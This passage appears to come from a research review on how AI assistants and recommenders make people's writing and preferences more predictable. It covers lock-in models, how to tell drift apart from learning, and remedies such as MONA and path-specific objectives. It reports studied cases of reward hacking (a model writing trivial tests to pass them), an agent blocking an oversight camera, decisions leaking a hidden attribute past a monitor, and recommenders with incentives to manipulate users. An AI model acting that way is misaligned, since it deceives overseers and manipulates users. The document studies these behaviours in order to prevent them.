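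Researchers disagree about which stage of training narrows a model's output. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that attributes the narrowing to the rankings. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) finds that the same training method can have different effects depending on the data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that training a model to imitate text can even make its output more varied than that text.

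Training on rankings can reward conventional writing, though. The same paper reports that human raters tend to favour answers to which an untuned model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more ratings would not remove that bias.

This rewards the model for predictable output but not for making its users predictable, so any narrowing of people's own writing would come from a feedback loop. A/B testing could still create an incentive to make users more predictable, as with recommenders, for example if a company kept whichever version of an autocomplete tool had the most suggestions accepted.

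### What people adopt

Some of the most direct evidence predates chatbots. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) had 109 people write 12 image captions each on a touchscreen keyboard. The keyboard showed three suggested words all the time, only when its confidence was high, or never. The researchers counted a word as predictable if the system would have suggested it before the writer typed its first letter, whether or not suggestions were shown. When people saw suggestions, they wrote shorter captions with fewer unpredictable words, for example writing "man" instead of "hitter". Arnold (2020) reports in his dissertation that whole-phrase suggestions had a stronger effect.

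Chatbots can supply the argument as well as the words. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. About half of the 55 used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled the control group's. The heavy users' essays clustered together, and the share that took a neutral position was 68.9 percent higher than in the control group.

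The trial randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People without a strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write the essay, so the rise in neutral essays may partly reflect who the heavy users were.

A second experiment avoids this problem by starting from the same drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues used essays about self-driving cars that 86 students had written in 2021 and revised after expert feedback. They gave the first drafts and the feedback to three language models. The students' revisions had changed the essays slightly and in different directions. The models changed them more, and in a common direction, even when told to make only minimal edits. The experiment measures only the edits that models offer, which a real writer could reject.

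Models from different companies also change style in similar ways. *Voice Under Revision* (Van Nuenen, 2026) tested three of them on rewriting 300 personal stories and tracked 13 features of style. All three moved every feature in the same direction, using fewer contractions and first-person pronouns, longer words and a more varied vocabulary. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced these changes by about a third. Despite the more varied vocabulary within each story, different people's stories became more alike, and it was harder to match a rewritten story to its original by style.

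*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) found that average surprisal, a measure of how hard words are to predict from their context, was 6.5 percent lower in texts written by language models than in matching human texts. A richer vocabulary does not necessarily make text less predictable, because models can use uncommon words where the context makes them easy to guess.

People also seem to be using AI to write outside experiments. A detector classed 21 percent of the 75,000 reviews for a major machine-learning conference in 2026 as AI-generated, although the organizers had forbidden such reviews. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that authors' native languages have become harder to detect from research abstracts since language models arrived.

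### When diversity survives

How much variety is lost depends on how people use the assistant. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two preregistered trials. In one, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the other, 400 wrote pitches for a camera. Half the participants in each trial could use a chatbot. Separately, half could earn a bonus for originality and the other half for quality.

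The chatbot's first full drafts were, on average, 43 percent more similar to one another than its users' final submissions were. Editing therefore restored much of the variety, but the submissions were still significantly more alike than unaided ones in 19 of 28 comparisons. In the camera trial, rewarding originality made the chatbot users' pitches more diverse on six of seven embedding measures, but they remained less diverse than pitches by people writing alone.

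In the story trial, people who kept little of the chatbot's text wrote stories that were about as diverse as those written without a chatbot. But participants chose how much to keep, so those who kept little might have written distinctive stories anyway. People with more experience of AI tended to keep more of its text, which suggests that the loss of diversity may not fade with practice.

The effect also seems to depend on when people use the assistant. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), a preregistered study of metaphors, found that the loss of diversity came mainly from letting AI supply the ideas. When people thought of the ideas themselves, groups from varied language backgrounds kept their advantage in diversity.

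### Two ways for models to train on a narrower source

Some of the text that people publish with AI help, or that models write alone, later becomes training data. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can narrow the public record. Selection favours the text that editors and ranking systems let through, and drift removes rare forms by chance. If 1 percent of passages contain a certain phrase, and the next model learns from 100 passages drawn at random, there is a 37 percent chance that none contains it. A model trained only on that model's output would then have no examples of the phrase to learn from.

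Models that train on the output of earlier models can lose the less common parts of the original data, which researchers call model collapse. In a typical experiment, from *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), each of ten generations learns from 50,000 passages that the previous one wrote, with no new human writing added. Continuing to add human data can prevent the collapse.

In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) point out that this remedy fails if people themselves have started to write differently. A developer can filter out text that a model wrote, but a caption that says "man" because a keyboard suggested it looks like ordinary human writing. Even text written without help may reflect habits picked up from an assistant. Old data would be free of this influence but would not show how people write now.

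### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that a loop of this kind could lock whole populations into false beliefs. In their mathematical model, one AI and a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes new, noisy measurements and consults the AI, which learns from everyone's current beliefs. People don't realize that the AI's answer partly repeats their own opinion, so they count the same evidence again.

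The outcome depends on λ₁, the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂, the weight each person gives to the AI's. False beliefs become permanent if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

Suppose an AI gives each of 100 people's reports a weight of 0.2, and each person gives the AI's output the same weight. If each person reports one unit of evidence, the AI collects 20 units, and each person takes 4 units back from it. This feedback grows fourfold with every round trip, so errors in the early measurements soon outweigh everything learned later. If both weights are 0.05, each person takes back only a quarter of a unit, so the feedback shrinks with every round trip and everyone converges on the truth.

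With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in, which Qiu and colleagues consider a fairly weak condition. But this condition assumes that the AI adds up everyone's confidence. If the AI averaged it instead, giving each person a weight of 1/(N − 1), the product would be λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves.

In this model, people can converge on either a false belief or the true one, so a fall in diversity is not enough to show that a population has locked in an error.

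Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each copy had an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", which was the same model with access to every copy's opinion. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. The copies received no new outside evidence, and their opinions may have converged so readily because they were all the same model.

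### What the WildChat logs show

To look for the loop among real users, Qiu and colleagues turned to WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. They extracted concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main measure of diversity is

D = 1 − log E[|T| / |Tᵤᵥ|] / log |T|,

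where |T| is the number of concepts in the tree and |Tᵤᵥ| is the number on the smallest branch containing two randomly chosen concepts. If the tree has a million concepts and that branch always has a thousand, D is 0.5. They concentrated on concepts to do with morality, politics or religion.

On this measure, the diversity of users' messages fell over the year for GPT-4 but rose for GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have been finding more uses for the models. They also found that the trend turned downwards at all three of the switches to a new model version that they could study, though the other measures gave mixed results for one switch. Among the most active 1 percent of users, updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

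Qiu and colleagues argue that most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend suggests that the new model version caused it. However, elections and university terms can also cause sudden changes. If a switch came in the week that thousands of students received the same ethics assignment, their messages would become less diverse whichever model they were using. The study had no comparison group that kept the old version.

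Even if the new versions did cause the change, a feedback loop may not have been involved. A version that gave shorter answers to moral questions would change what people typed next, even if its developers had never trained it on users' data. A company would have to isolate the loop by randomly assigning people to two versions that differed only in whether they had learned from recent users. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they are not certain why diversity dropped.

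### Shared and personalized assistants

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model what would happen to writing style under different kinds of assistant. Each author has a preferred style and moves part of the way towards the assistant's:

final style = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × assistant's style.

Here λ is the pressure to conform. The assistant may be fixed, retrained on everyone's writing, or personalized. A personalized assistant learns partly from its own user, with weight ρ, and partly from the whole population.

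Suppose Ana prefers to use contractions 80 percent of the time and Bo 20 percent, and λ is 0.5. The last two columns give the entropy of the choice between "don't" and "do not" for a predictor that is given the writer's identity and for one that is not.

| Assistant | Ana | Bo | Entropy, author known | Entropy, author unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 0.72 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Shared, fixed at 10% | 45% | 15% | 0.80 bits | 0.88 bits |
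| Shared, retrained | 65% | 35% | 0.93 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Personalized, ρ = 2/3 | 72.5% | 27.5% | 0.85 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Personalized, ρ = 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.72 bits | 1.00 bits |

Both shared assistants halve the gap between the authors. Thejaswi and colleagues prove that when authors are under equal pressure, retraining changes the style they converge towards but not how close together they end up. Personalization multiplies the original gap by (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ) instead of 1 − λ. This preserves more diversity if the assistant gives some weight, ρ, to its own user's writing and the user keeps some attachment to their own style. If ρ is zero, all the personalized assistants end up the same.

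The retrained assistant makes Ana and Bo more alike but also makes each harder to predict, because it moves both towards using contractions half the time. Writing narrows when the assistant strongly favours one form. If it never used contractions and λ were 0.9, Ana would use them 8 percent of the time and Bo 2 percent, and the entropy given the author would fall to 0.27 bits. The models van Nuenen tested did lean one way on contractions.

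Thejaswi and colleagues also model writers who choose how far to conform to the assistant's style, weighing readability against authenticity (keeping their own style) and distinctiveness (standing out from others). If others value variety, writers who conform at all conform more than is best for the group, because they ignore how their own distinctiveness benefits everyone else. For example, if the weights on readability, authenticity and distinctiveness are 3, 1 and 1, each writer moves two-thirds of the way to the assistant's style, when halfway would be best for the group. Jo and Raghavan found higher diversity when they rewarded originality, which fits this account, but nobody has estimated the weights for real writers.

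Qiu and colleagues argue that personalization replaces one large echo chamber with a small one for each user. In their model, a single person and an AI can lock in a false belief together if they trust each other enough. A measure of differences between people would miss this drawback.

### Whether anyone has closed the loop

In June 2026, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno wrote that the full loop, in which AI systems homogenize people's writing and are then trained on it, "remains unstudied". Qiu and colleagues had already looked for it in chat logs, but nobody had run an experiment that included both human writers and retraining.

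A search for later work found no such experiment. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (October 2026) places people at different stages of a mostly automated writing process, but it examines where they should contribute, not what happens when models retrain on the results. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (October 2026) still describes the connection between recursive training and the language of real communities as an open empirical question.

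A direct test would have groups of people write with an assistant for several rounds. Researchers would retrain the assistant on the group's writing after each round in some groups and leave it unchanged in others. They would also need to collect writing that people did without help. Otherwise, a retrained model might predict its users better only because their writing contained the previous model's words.

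## Detecting the drift and telling it apart from learning

Suppose a video service replaces its click predictor, and six months later the average prediction error has fallen by a quarter. The new model may be better at predicting users than the old one was, or the users may have become easier to predict. Either would lower the error, so the service can't tell which happened from the error alone. It has to compare both models on users the new model has influenced and on users it hasn't.

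### Two models and two groups of users

The service can randomly assign its users to two groups. The exposed group gets recommendations based on the new model, and the unexposed group stays on the old one, as in the Netflix holdback experiment. Six months later, engineers score both models on both groups. They can score the new model on unexposed users without letting its predictions affect what anyone sees. The losses in this example are average surprisals in bits.

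| | Unexposed users | Exposed users |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| New model | 0.52 | 0.45 |

On unexposed users, the new model's loss is 0.08 bits lower than the old model's. The new model hasn't influenced these people, so this part of the improvement comes from learning. The new model's loss is another 0.07 bits lower on exposed users. The model is the same for both groups, so this part comes from a change in the population.

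Hardt and colleagues use the same split to define learning and steering. If φ is the old model and θ the new one, the new model's performative risk is

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)],

where R(φ, θ) is the new model's loss on people who are living with the old one. In the example, 0.45 = 0.52 − 0.07. Hardt and colleagues call the equation a tautology, because R(φ, θ) cancels out. It is still useful, because an experiment can measure the two parts separately.

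The split between learning and population change depends on which we count first. We can see this from the old model's loss on exposed users, which is not in the equation. The change in the population lowered the old model's loss by only 0.05 bits. If we count this drop first, the remaining 0.10 bits are learning. The exposed users have changed in a way that suits the new model better than the old one.

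Both models have to stay frozen during the experiment. If the new model kept learning from exposed users, it would fit them better than unexposed users, and some of the 0.07 bits would come from learning rather than drift.

A model's loss can also fall when people become harder to predict. Suppose the new model wrongly gives quiz videos a 60 percent chance of a click. Unexposed users click on 10 percent of them, while exposed users, who see them everywhere, click on 40 percent. The model's loss on these videos falls from 1.26 bits to 1.09 because the click rate has moved closer to the model's wrong estimate, but the entropy of the clicks rises from 0.47 bits to 0.97. To check for this, engineers can train a fresh predictor on each group, with the same amount of data, and compare how well they predict clicks.

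The two groups also see different videos, so exposed users may be easier to predict only because reactions to their videos are easier to predict. The service can put a few randomly chosen videos in everyone's feed and calculate the losses on those alone. Any difference that remains is more likely to come from the users themselves.

### How far a company can move people

Hardt and colleagues also define performative power, a measure of how much a company could change people's behaviour:

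P = max over f of the average of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is person u's current data, z_f(u) is what that data would be if the company deployed model f, and the average is over everyone. If the data are minutes spent watching a genre, and one possible ranking would change viewing by an average of four minutes per person, then P is at least four minutes.

This limits how much a company can gain from steering. If changing someone's viewing by one minute can alter the loss by at most 0.01 bits, a steering effect of 0.07 bits requires an average change of at least seven minutes. Hardt and colleagues prove that when performative power is low, a company can do almost as well by training on historical data as by accounting for its own influence.

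Researchers outside the company can sometimes find a lower bound for P without running an experiment. When two videos with nearly equal scores end up in first and second place, the difference in their views shows how much position matters. But performative power includes changes in any direction, so a company may have a lot of it without making anyone more predictable.

### Comparing people at the same time

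Suppose the service had measured its unexposed users in spring and its exposed users during a football World Cup. Many people would be watching the same matches every day, making them easier for any model to predict. If the new model's loss on unexposed users had also fallen during the tournament, from 0.52 to 0.48 bits, only 0.03 of the apparent 0.07 bits would be due to exposure.

Such outside influences can be large. Xu and colleagues describe a study of bank customers by Bezbochina and colleagues, in which predictions became less accurate during the Covid-19 pandemic. The most predictable customers soon returned to their regular habits, while the behavior of the least predictable remained unstable for much longer. A bank that introduced a new model just before the pandemic could have mistaken these changes for effects of the model.

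Measuring both groups at once removes the effect of outside influences that act on them equally. But the test would underestimate the new model's effect if the model also affected the unexposed group indirectly. For example, video makers may change what they produce to suit the new model, and both groups would then see those videos.

Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but they can become different if people leave. Suppose the new model's average loss is 0.45 bits for 80 percent of users and 0.80 bits for the other 20 percent, which gives an overall average of 0.52. If all the harder-to-predict users leave the exposed group, its average falls to 0.45. Their leaving would account for the entire 0.07-bit gap between the groups, even though nobody's habits have changed.

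To detect this, engineers can score the new model on what the remaining exposed users did before the experiment. If its loss there is already 0.45 bits, the people who stayed were easy to predict before the experiment began. Engineers should also compare how many people left each group.

### When everyone has been exposed

A company may have already given the model to everyone, leaving no unexposed group. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes temporarily replacing some of the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern. Its CheckerBoard method divides cases into groups, gives every case in a group the same prediction, and swaps the predictions at regular intervals.

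A bank could approve all applicants below a certain income and reject everyone above it for a month, do the reverse the next month, and keep alternating. If approvals attract similar applicants, each group should grow in the months when the bank approves it. A recession might also change who applies, but its effect is unlikely to reverse every time the bank swaps its rule.

The researchers tested the method on simulated streams of 100,000 cases. It detected strong feedback reliably, and detection improved when each pattern stayed in place for longer. When there was no feedback, it raised a false alarm in up to 20 percent of runs. They call this rate low, but their statistical threshold was 1 percent.

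DDM, a standard detector that raises an alarm when a model's error increases, never detected the feedback in these simulations, because the feedback didn't increase the error. A company that monitors its model this way would miss changes that make its users easier to predict. Another detector, ADWIN, monitors the data rather than the error. It detected most of the feedback when the model was causing it, but it cannot distinguish changes caused by the model from other changes.

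CheckerBoard has to run before people finish adjusting to the model, because a settled population no longer changes in response to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a stable point to an echo chamber, where nothing in the current data shows that a different model might do better.

The method also requires deliberately wrong predictions, so a bank would have to make bad loans, and a hospital could hardly use it. Gower-Winter and colleagues had no real data with known feedback, so they added artificial feedback to three existing datasets. The method worked well on two but failed on credit-card fraud, where only 0.17 percent of cases were fraudulent. It detects only whether predictions affect which cases arrive, so a company would still need to check whether those cases are easier to predict.

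### Estimating how predictable a person is

A fresh predictor trained on each group may miss patterns that a better one would find. Researchers can instead estimate each person's entropy from the sequence of their choices, then use the Fano equation, given earlier, to turn it into a ceiling on accuracy. Xu and colleagues describe a common estimate of entropy:

S = t log₂ t / Σ Λᵢ.

Here t is the number of choices, and Λᵢ is the length of the shortest run starting at choice i that has not appeared earlier in the record. If the record ends before the run becomes new, Λᵢ is one more than the number of choices left. Someone who often repeats earlier runs has large values of Λᵢ and therefore low estimated entropy.

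Suppose a listener strictly alternates between jazz and folk. Once we know the pattern, each choice is certain, so the true entropy is zero. After eight choices, the values of Λ are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 4, 3 and 2, which add up to 22. The estimate is 8 × 3 / 22, or 1.09 bits, more than the 1 bit of a fair coin toss.

| Choices recorded | Estimated entropy | Ceiling on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.09 bits | 50% |
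| 64 | 0.36 bits | 93% |
| 512 | 0.07 bits | 99% |

The Fano equation has no solution for the first row, because 1.09 bits exceeds the 1-bit maximum for two options, so the table gives the accuracy of a random guess there. Only the length of the record has changed, even though the listener seems to become far more predictable.

A recommender that gets people to watch more also gives them longer histories, which could easily mislead a platform because exposed users would look more predictable even if their habits were the same as other users'. In *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems*, Xu, Ding and Li (2026) found that active users generally had higher estimated predictability. They suggest that longer records make stable tastes easier to observe, but also that active users have more concentrated interests. Researchers can remove the effect of length by using the same number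 of choices for each user.

The ceiling on predictability also depends on how researchers divide up the record. Xu and colleagues describe a study of web browsing by Kulshrestha and colleagues. The ceiling was 80 to 90 percent when the researchers recorded the site where each person spent the most time in each interval, but 60 to 80 percent when they recorded only the order of visits. Someone who stays on one site for an hour produces a run of identical entries in the first kind of record but a single entry in the second.

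The Fano equation also needs C, the number of options. Suppose a listener chooses at random among four albums, with equal probability. The entropy is 2 bits, and the best possible guess is right 25 percent of the time, which is what the equation gives when C is 4. But if an analyst sets C to the size of the service's catalogue, the ceiling is 81 percent for 100 albums, 89 percent for 10,000 and 92 percent for a million. Adding albums that the listener never plays would then make the listener look more predictable.

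For people's movements, Smith and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only the places that someone could reach in one step, which lowered some estimates by more than 30 percent. A music listener can jump to any album, so there is no equivalent limit. One proposal for recommenders is to lengthen the recommended list until accuracy stops improving much, and to use that length as C. The estimate then depends on a particular recommender, though it was meant to measure people independently of any model.

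Xu, Ding and Li avoid C by using 2^(−S) as a lower limit on the accuracy of the best predictor. The average surprisal S can't be lower than the surprisal of the most probable choice. If that choice has probability p, then S ≥ −log₂ p, so p ≥ 2^(−S). For the listener with four albums, the limit is 25 percent however large the catalogue is.

Together, the two limits bracket the accuracy of the best guess. For the person in the earlier example who picked among four items with unequal probabilities, the best guess is right 50 percent of the time, the lower limit is 30 percent and the Fano ceiling is 53 percent. If that person drops the two rarest items and chooses evenly between the others, the lower limit rises to 50 percent. So the lower limit, like the Fano ceiling, can rise without the best guess becoming more accurate.

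Xu, Ding and Li tested their estimate in simulations where they knew the true ceiling. Its typical error was 0.03 in one simulation and 0.08 in another, compared with 0.28 and 0.40 for the Fano estimate. The advantage was smaller on 11 real datasets, where their estimate had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the accuracy of the best recommender they trained, compared with 0.86 for the Fano estimate.

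In that comparison, a recommender counted as accurate if the next item appeared anywhere in its top 20. On three of the datasets, the best recommender never ranked the next item first. The real-data results therefore support using these estimates to rank groups, but are weak evidence that the percentages are correct. To detect drift, researchers should compare exposed and unexposed people over the same period, with equally long records and the same set of options.

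### Whether the system has an incentive

If exposed users become more predictable, engineers may want to know whether the system gained from changing them. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses this with causal influence diagrams. Each diagram contains the system's decision, the utility it is trained to increase, and other variables, with arrows from causes to effects.

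They say that a system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if influencing that variable is a way for it to get more utility. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. In their example, a recommender chooses posts, the posts influence a user's opinions, and the opinions affect clicks:

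posts → opinions after reading → clicks.

The recommender is rewarded for clicks, so it may have an incentive to change the user's opinions. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, and the recommender might benefit from changing them, but its choice of posts can't affect them.

We can work out the incentive if we know the probabilities. Suppose an apolitical post leaves a user calm and gets a click 30 percent of the time. A political post makes the user angry and gets a click 50 percent of the time, but a calm user would click on it only 20 percent of the time. The recommender does best by showing the political post. If the user saw that post but kept the opinions they would have had after the apolitical one, the click rate would drop from 50 to 20 percent. Those 30 percentage points depend on changing the user's opinions, so the recommender has an incentive to change them in this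 case.

The diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. The arrows would be the same if anger lowered the click rate, or raised it by only a thousandth of a percentage point. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of incentives and requires knowing the causal relationships. Their definition also concerns optimal behaviour, while a real recommender may never discover that angry users click more. Krueger and colleagues' unit tests are more useful for finding out whether it does.

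The diagram can also miss an incentive if it leaves out part of the training process. For a myopic recommender, no path runs from its choices through users' behaviour tomorrow to its accuracy today. But if an outer loop selects among recommenders every month, a diagram of that loop has a path through users' behaviour.

If the diagram is correct and has no such path, the system has no incentive to change people, but a feedback loop can still change them as a side effect.

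### Which changes are legitimate

Some changes that make the world more predictable are welcome. If a collision-warning system reduces the share of dangerous road situations that end in a crash from one in ten to one in a hundred, the entropy of the outcome falls from 0.47 bits to 0.08. Krueger and colleagues call such warnings self-refuting predictions, because a driver who brakes in time prevents the crash that the system predicted. Similarly, a listener may try dozens of kinds of music, find one they love and play it every evening, which makes their listening easier to predict even though nothing has gone wrong.

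Krueger and colleagues judge a change by whether it fits the system's goal. A collision warning that prevents crashes is doing its job, but a news recommender that manipulates its readers is not, because its job is to predict the interests they already have. This test works well when everyone agrees on the goal, but a company could say that its recommender is meant to keep people watching, and a change that made them watch compulsively would then count as success. In the office electricity simulation, steadier consumption was part of the designers' goal, but the workers' new routine included a spike in demand just before prices rose.

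Fybish and Susnjak describe a related disagreement over predictions that influence people. On what Khosrowi calls the appraisal view, this influence can be good, and designers may use it to bring about better outcomes. On the mitigation view, designers should counteract it. Khosrowi finds neither view satisfactory, because pursuing good outcomes may make predictions less credible, and always counteracting the influence may give up its benefits.

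Another approach is to ask the people affected. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes reflective endorsement, which means that a person still supports what happened when they look back on it. They judge it by the preferences they have then, so the answer depends on when we ask. Someone might be delighted with a video feed after a week, regret the lost evenings after a year, and feel indifferent after ten years.

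People's judgments in hindsight are least reliable when a system has changed what they value. A reader whose news feed has made them a committed partisan may be grateful for the change. Asking people beforehand doesn't solve the problem, because someone who disliked opera would have rejected the recommendations that led them to love it.

We could ask people how they want their preferences to change rather than which preferences they want to have. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) calls these wishes preference-change preferences. It draws on Sunstein's view that an influence is manipulative if it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice. By this test, a feed that secretly wore down someone's resistance would be manipulative even if they later approved. But the test could cover too much, because people often come to like a song through repetition, without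 reflecting on it. The paper also notes that a weak wish about one's preferences should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Someone may vaguely wish they enjoyed foreign news but care much more about watching football tonight.

A third criterion is whether the change would have happened without the system. A randomized experiment can answer this for a group on average, but not for any one person. The answer also depends on what the system is compared with, since people without the new recommender may still be using the old one. And the answer may not matter morally. Braking at a warning is fine even though the drivers would not have braked without it, and addiction to a gambling app is bad even if the person would otherwise have become addicted to another one.

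| Change | Serves the system's purpose | Person endorses it later | Would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver brakes after a warning | Yes | Yes | No |
| A service introduces a listener to music they come to love | Yes | Yes | No |
| A news feed makes a reader a contented partisan | Depends on who sets the purpose | Yes | No |
| A gambling app gets someone addicted who would have found another app | Yes, for its owner | No | Yes |

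As a test of legitimacy, the last criterion gives the wrong answer in three of the four cases. It is better for finding out whether the system was responsible. Endorsement is a better test of legitimacy, but it fails in the reader's case because the system may have changed the reader's judgment.

Any test based only on the result has trouble with cases like this. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes people who learn more about what they already wanted from people whose values change. A system that tries to satisfy someone's current preferences may end up manipulating them, and preventing this requires a view about which changes are legitimate. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that we have to understand the mechanism behind a change. If someone's later choices differ from their earlier ones because they have worked out what they think, the later choices are a better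 guide.

Click records seldom show why a person's choices have narrowed. Suppose two people now listen only to ambient music. One tried 30 genres before choosing it, while the other clicked on an ambient album once and has been offered little else since. The service could offer both of them a wide range of music for a month. If the second person starts listening to other things, the narrow selection was probably limiting their choices. If they go back to ambient music, they may have liked it all along, or they may have come to like it because they heard little else.

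## Penalties and training changes that discourage the drift

A company would find it hard to write a rule that forbids its recommender from changing people in ways they would not want, because few people could say which political views a news reader ought to have, let alone how heavily to penalize each departure from them. Most proposed remedies avoid judging preferences directly and instead remove the system's incentive to change people, compare its effects with some default, or correct the data it learns from.

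### Keeping the learner short-sighted

Myopic training should remove a learner's incentive to change its users, but in the unit tests it often failed to do so when an outer loop copied the best learners. As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, in which many learners train in parallel in separate copies of the environment and each moves to a different copy after every step. If a learner lowers its own score to make one copy easier, another learner benefits.

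The game against one's past self shows the effect. Suppose agent A always cooperates and agent B always defects.

| | A's reward per step | B's reward per step | Agent that the outer loop copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent stays in its own copy | 0 | −0.5 | A |
| The agents swap copies after every step | −1 | 0.5 | B |

When A and B swap, A is harmed by B's defections and B benefits from A's cooperation. Selection then favours defecting, the myopic behaviour the designers wanted.

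With context swapping, the results of both unit tests were close to those without an outer loop, and the Q-learning agents no longer settled into cooperation. The main exception was a population of ten agents with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. In a population that small, a cooperator may often move into a copy of the environment that another cooperator has just left.

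In the simulated news service, however, context swapping did not significantly change how fast or how far readers shifted when an outer loop was running. Without an outer loop, it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this setting because the copies diverge, so the best recommendation in one may be wrong in the next. This problem doesn't arise in the unit tests because their environments have only two states.

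A real platform could imitate context swapping by randomly reassigning users to different versions of its recommender every day. With 20 versions, a version that made someone easier to predict would have only a 5 percent chance of serving that person the next day. But the company could no longer compare the versions' long-term effects, including good ones such as helping people find music they still enjoy a year later.

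### Foresight from an overseer

Short-sighted training may also make recommendations repetitive, as the engineers behind RecoMind argued. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep some foresight without rewarding an agent for the later consequences of its actions. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step the agent maximizes

immediate reward + approval,

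where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without observing what it leads to. A music recommender could earn approval for suggesting an unfamiliar composer because an editor expects the listener to value the discovery. It would earn nothing extra if the listener then used the service more.

One of their experiments closely resembles steering, because the agent could make its own later task easier. A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned reward for each test it passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. It earned high reward, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model earned less reward but wrote better programs. The same rules determined both models'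 rewards at each step, but only ordinary training let the reward for the program influence how the model wrote the tests.

In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from its summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer. The decisions still depended on nationality after ordinary training, even though a monitor checked the summaries for it, but not after MONA training.

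The researchers varied the agent's horizon in a small grid world. The agent earns a point for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole, but a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can push in both boxes if it uses one to block the camera. Agents with longer horizons learned to do this, while an agent with a one-step horizon didn't. But when the researchers added noise to the approval, an agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

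Whether approval discourages the drift depends on where the approval comes from. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring the result, and the decisions again depended on nationality. A recommender company could make the same mistake by basing approval on a model of customer retention. If past recommendations kept people on the service by changing what they wanted, approval based on that model would favor similar recommendations.

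MONA also doesn't prevent harm that earns reward in a single step, as it did for the simulated therapist that Williams and colleagues trained. It doesn't stop a company from training several myopic recommenders and keeping whichever does best in a month-long A/B test.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because an agent limited to plans its overseer can appreciate will miss some good ones. They advised developers to improve their monitoring first.

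### Cutting the path through preferences

An agent can have an incentive to change someone's opinions only if its decision can affect its reward through those opinions. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, change the reward so that this effect no longer counts. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Their method scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have after some default action.

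In the earlier example, a political post gets more clicks than an apolitical one (50 percent versus 30) only because it makes the user angry. If the default is the apolitical post, the method scores the political post as if the user had stayed calm. The political post's score falls from 50 percent to 20, below the apolitical post's 30, so the recommender chooses the apolitical post.

The recommender then has no reason to make the user angry, but no reason to keep them calm either. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. An agent trained on the path-specific objective goes the long way, but if the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short way. Similarly,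 a recommender that accidentally made a user more partisan would then serve that user's new tastes.

Designers can estimate the default by simulating how preferences would develop under a policy they trust, assuming a rule for how preferences change, or freezing preferences at their current values. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tried all three in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation by changing the score that the outer loop used to decide which recommenders to copy. In the frozen version, for example, they scored recommenders by readers' original interests.

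Over 100 runs, every version reduced the change in readers' interests, lost little accuracy, and added less than 15 percent to training time. In the same experiment, context swapping reduced the change at first because it slowed the recommenders' learning. Later it made them more accurate, and readers' interests ended up changing more.

This happened because the simulation makes readers more interested in whatever they see, and an accurate recommender keeps showing them the same topics. For the same reason, interests still drifted under the path-specific objectives, and somewhat even under a random recommender. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if its side effects are harmless, a property that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call stability.

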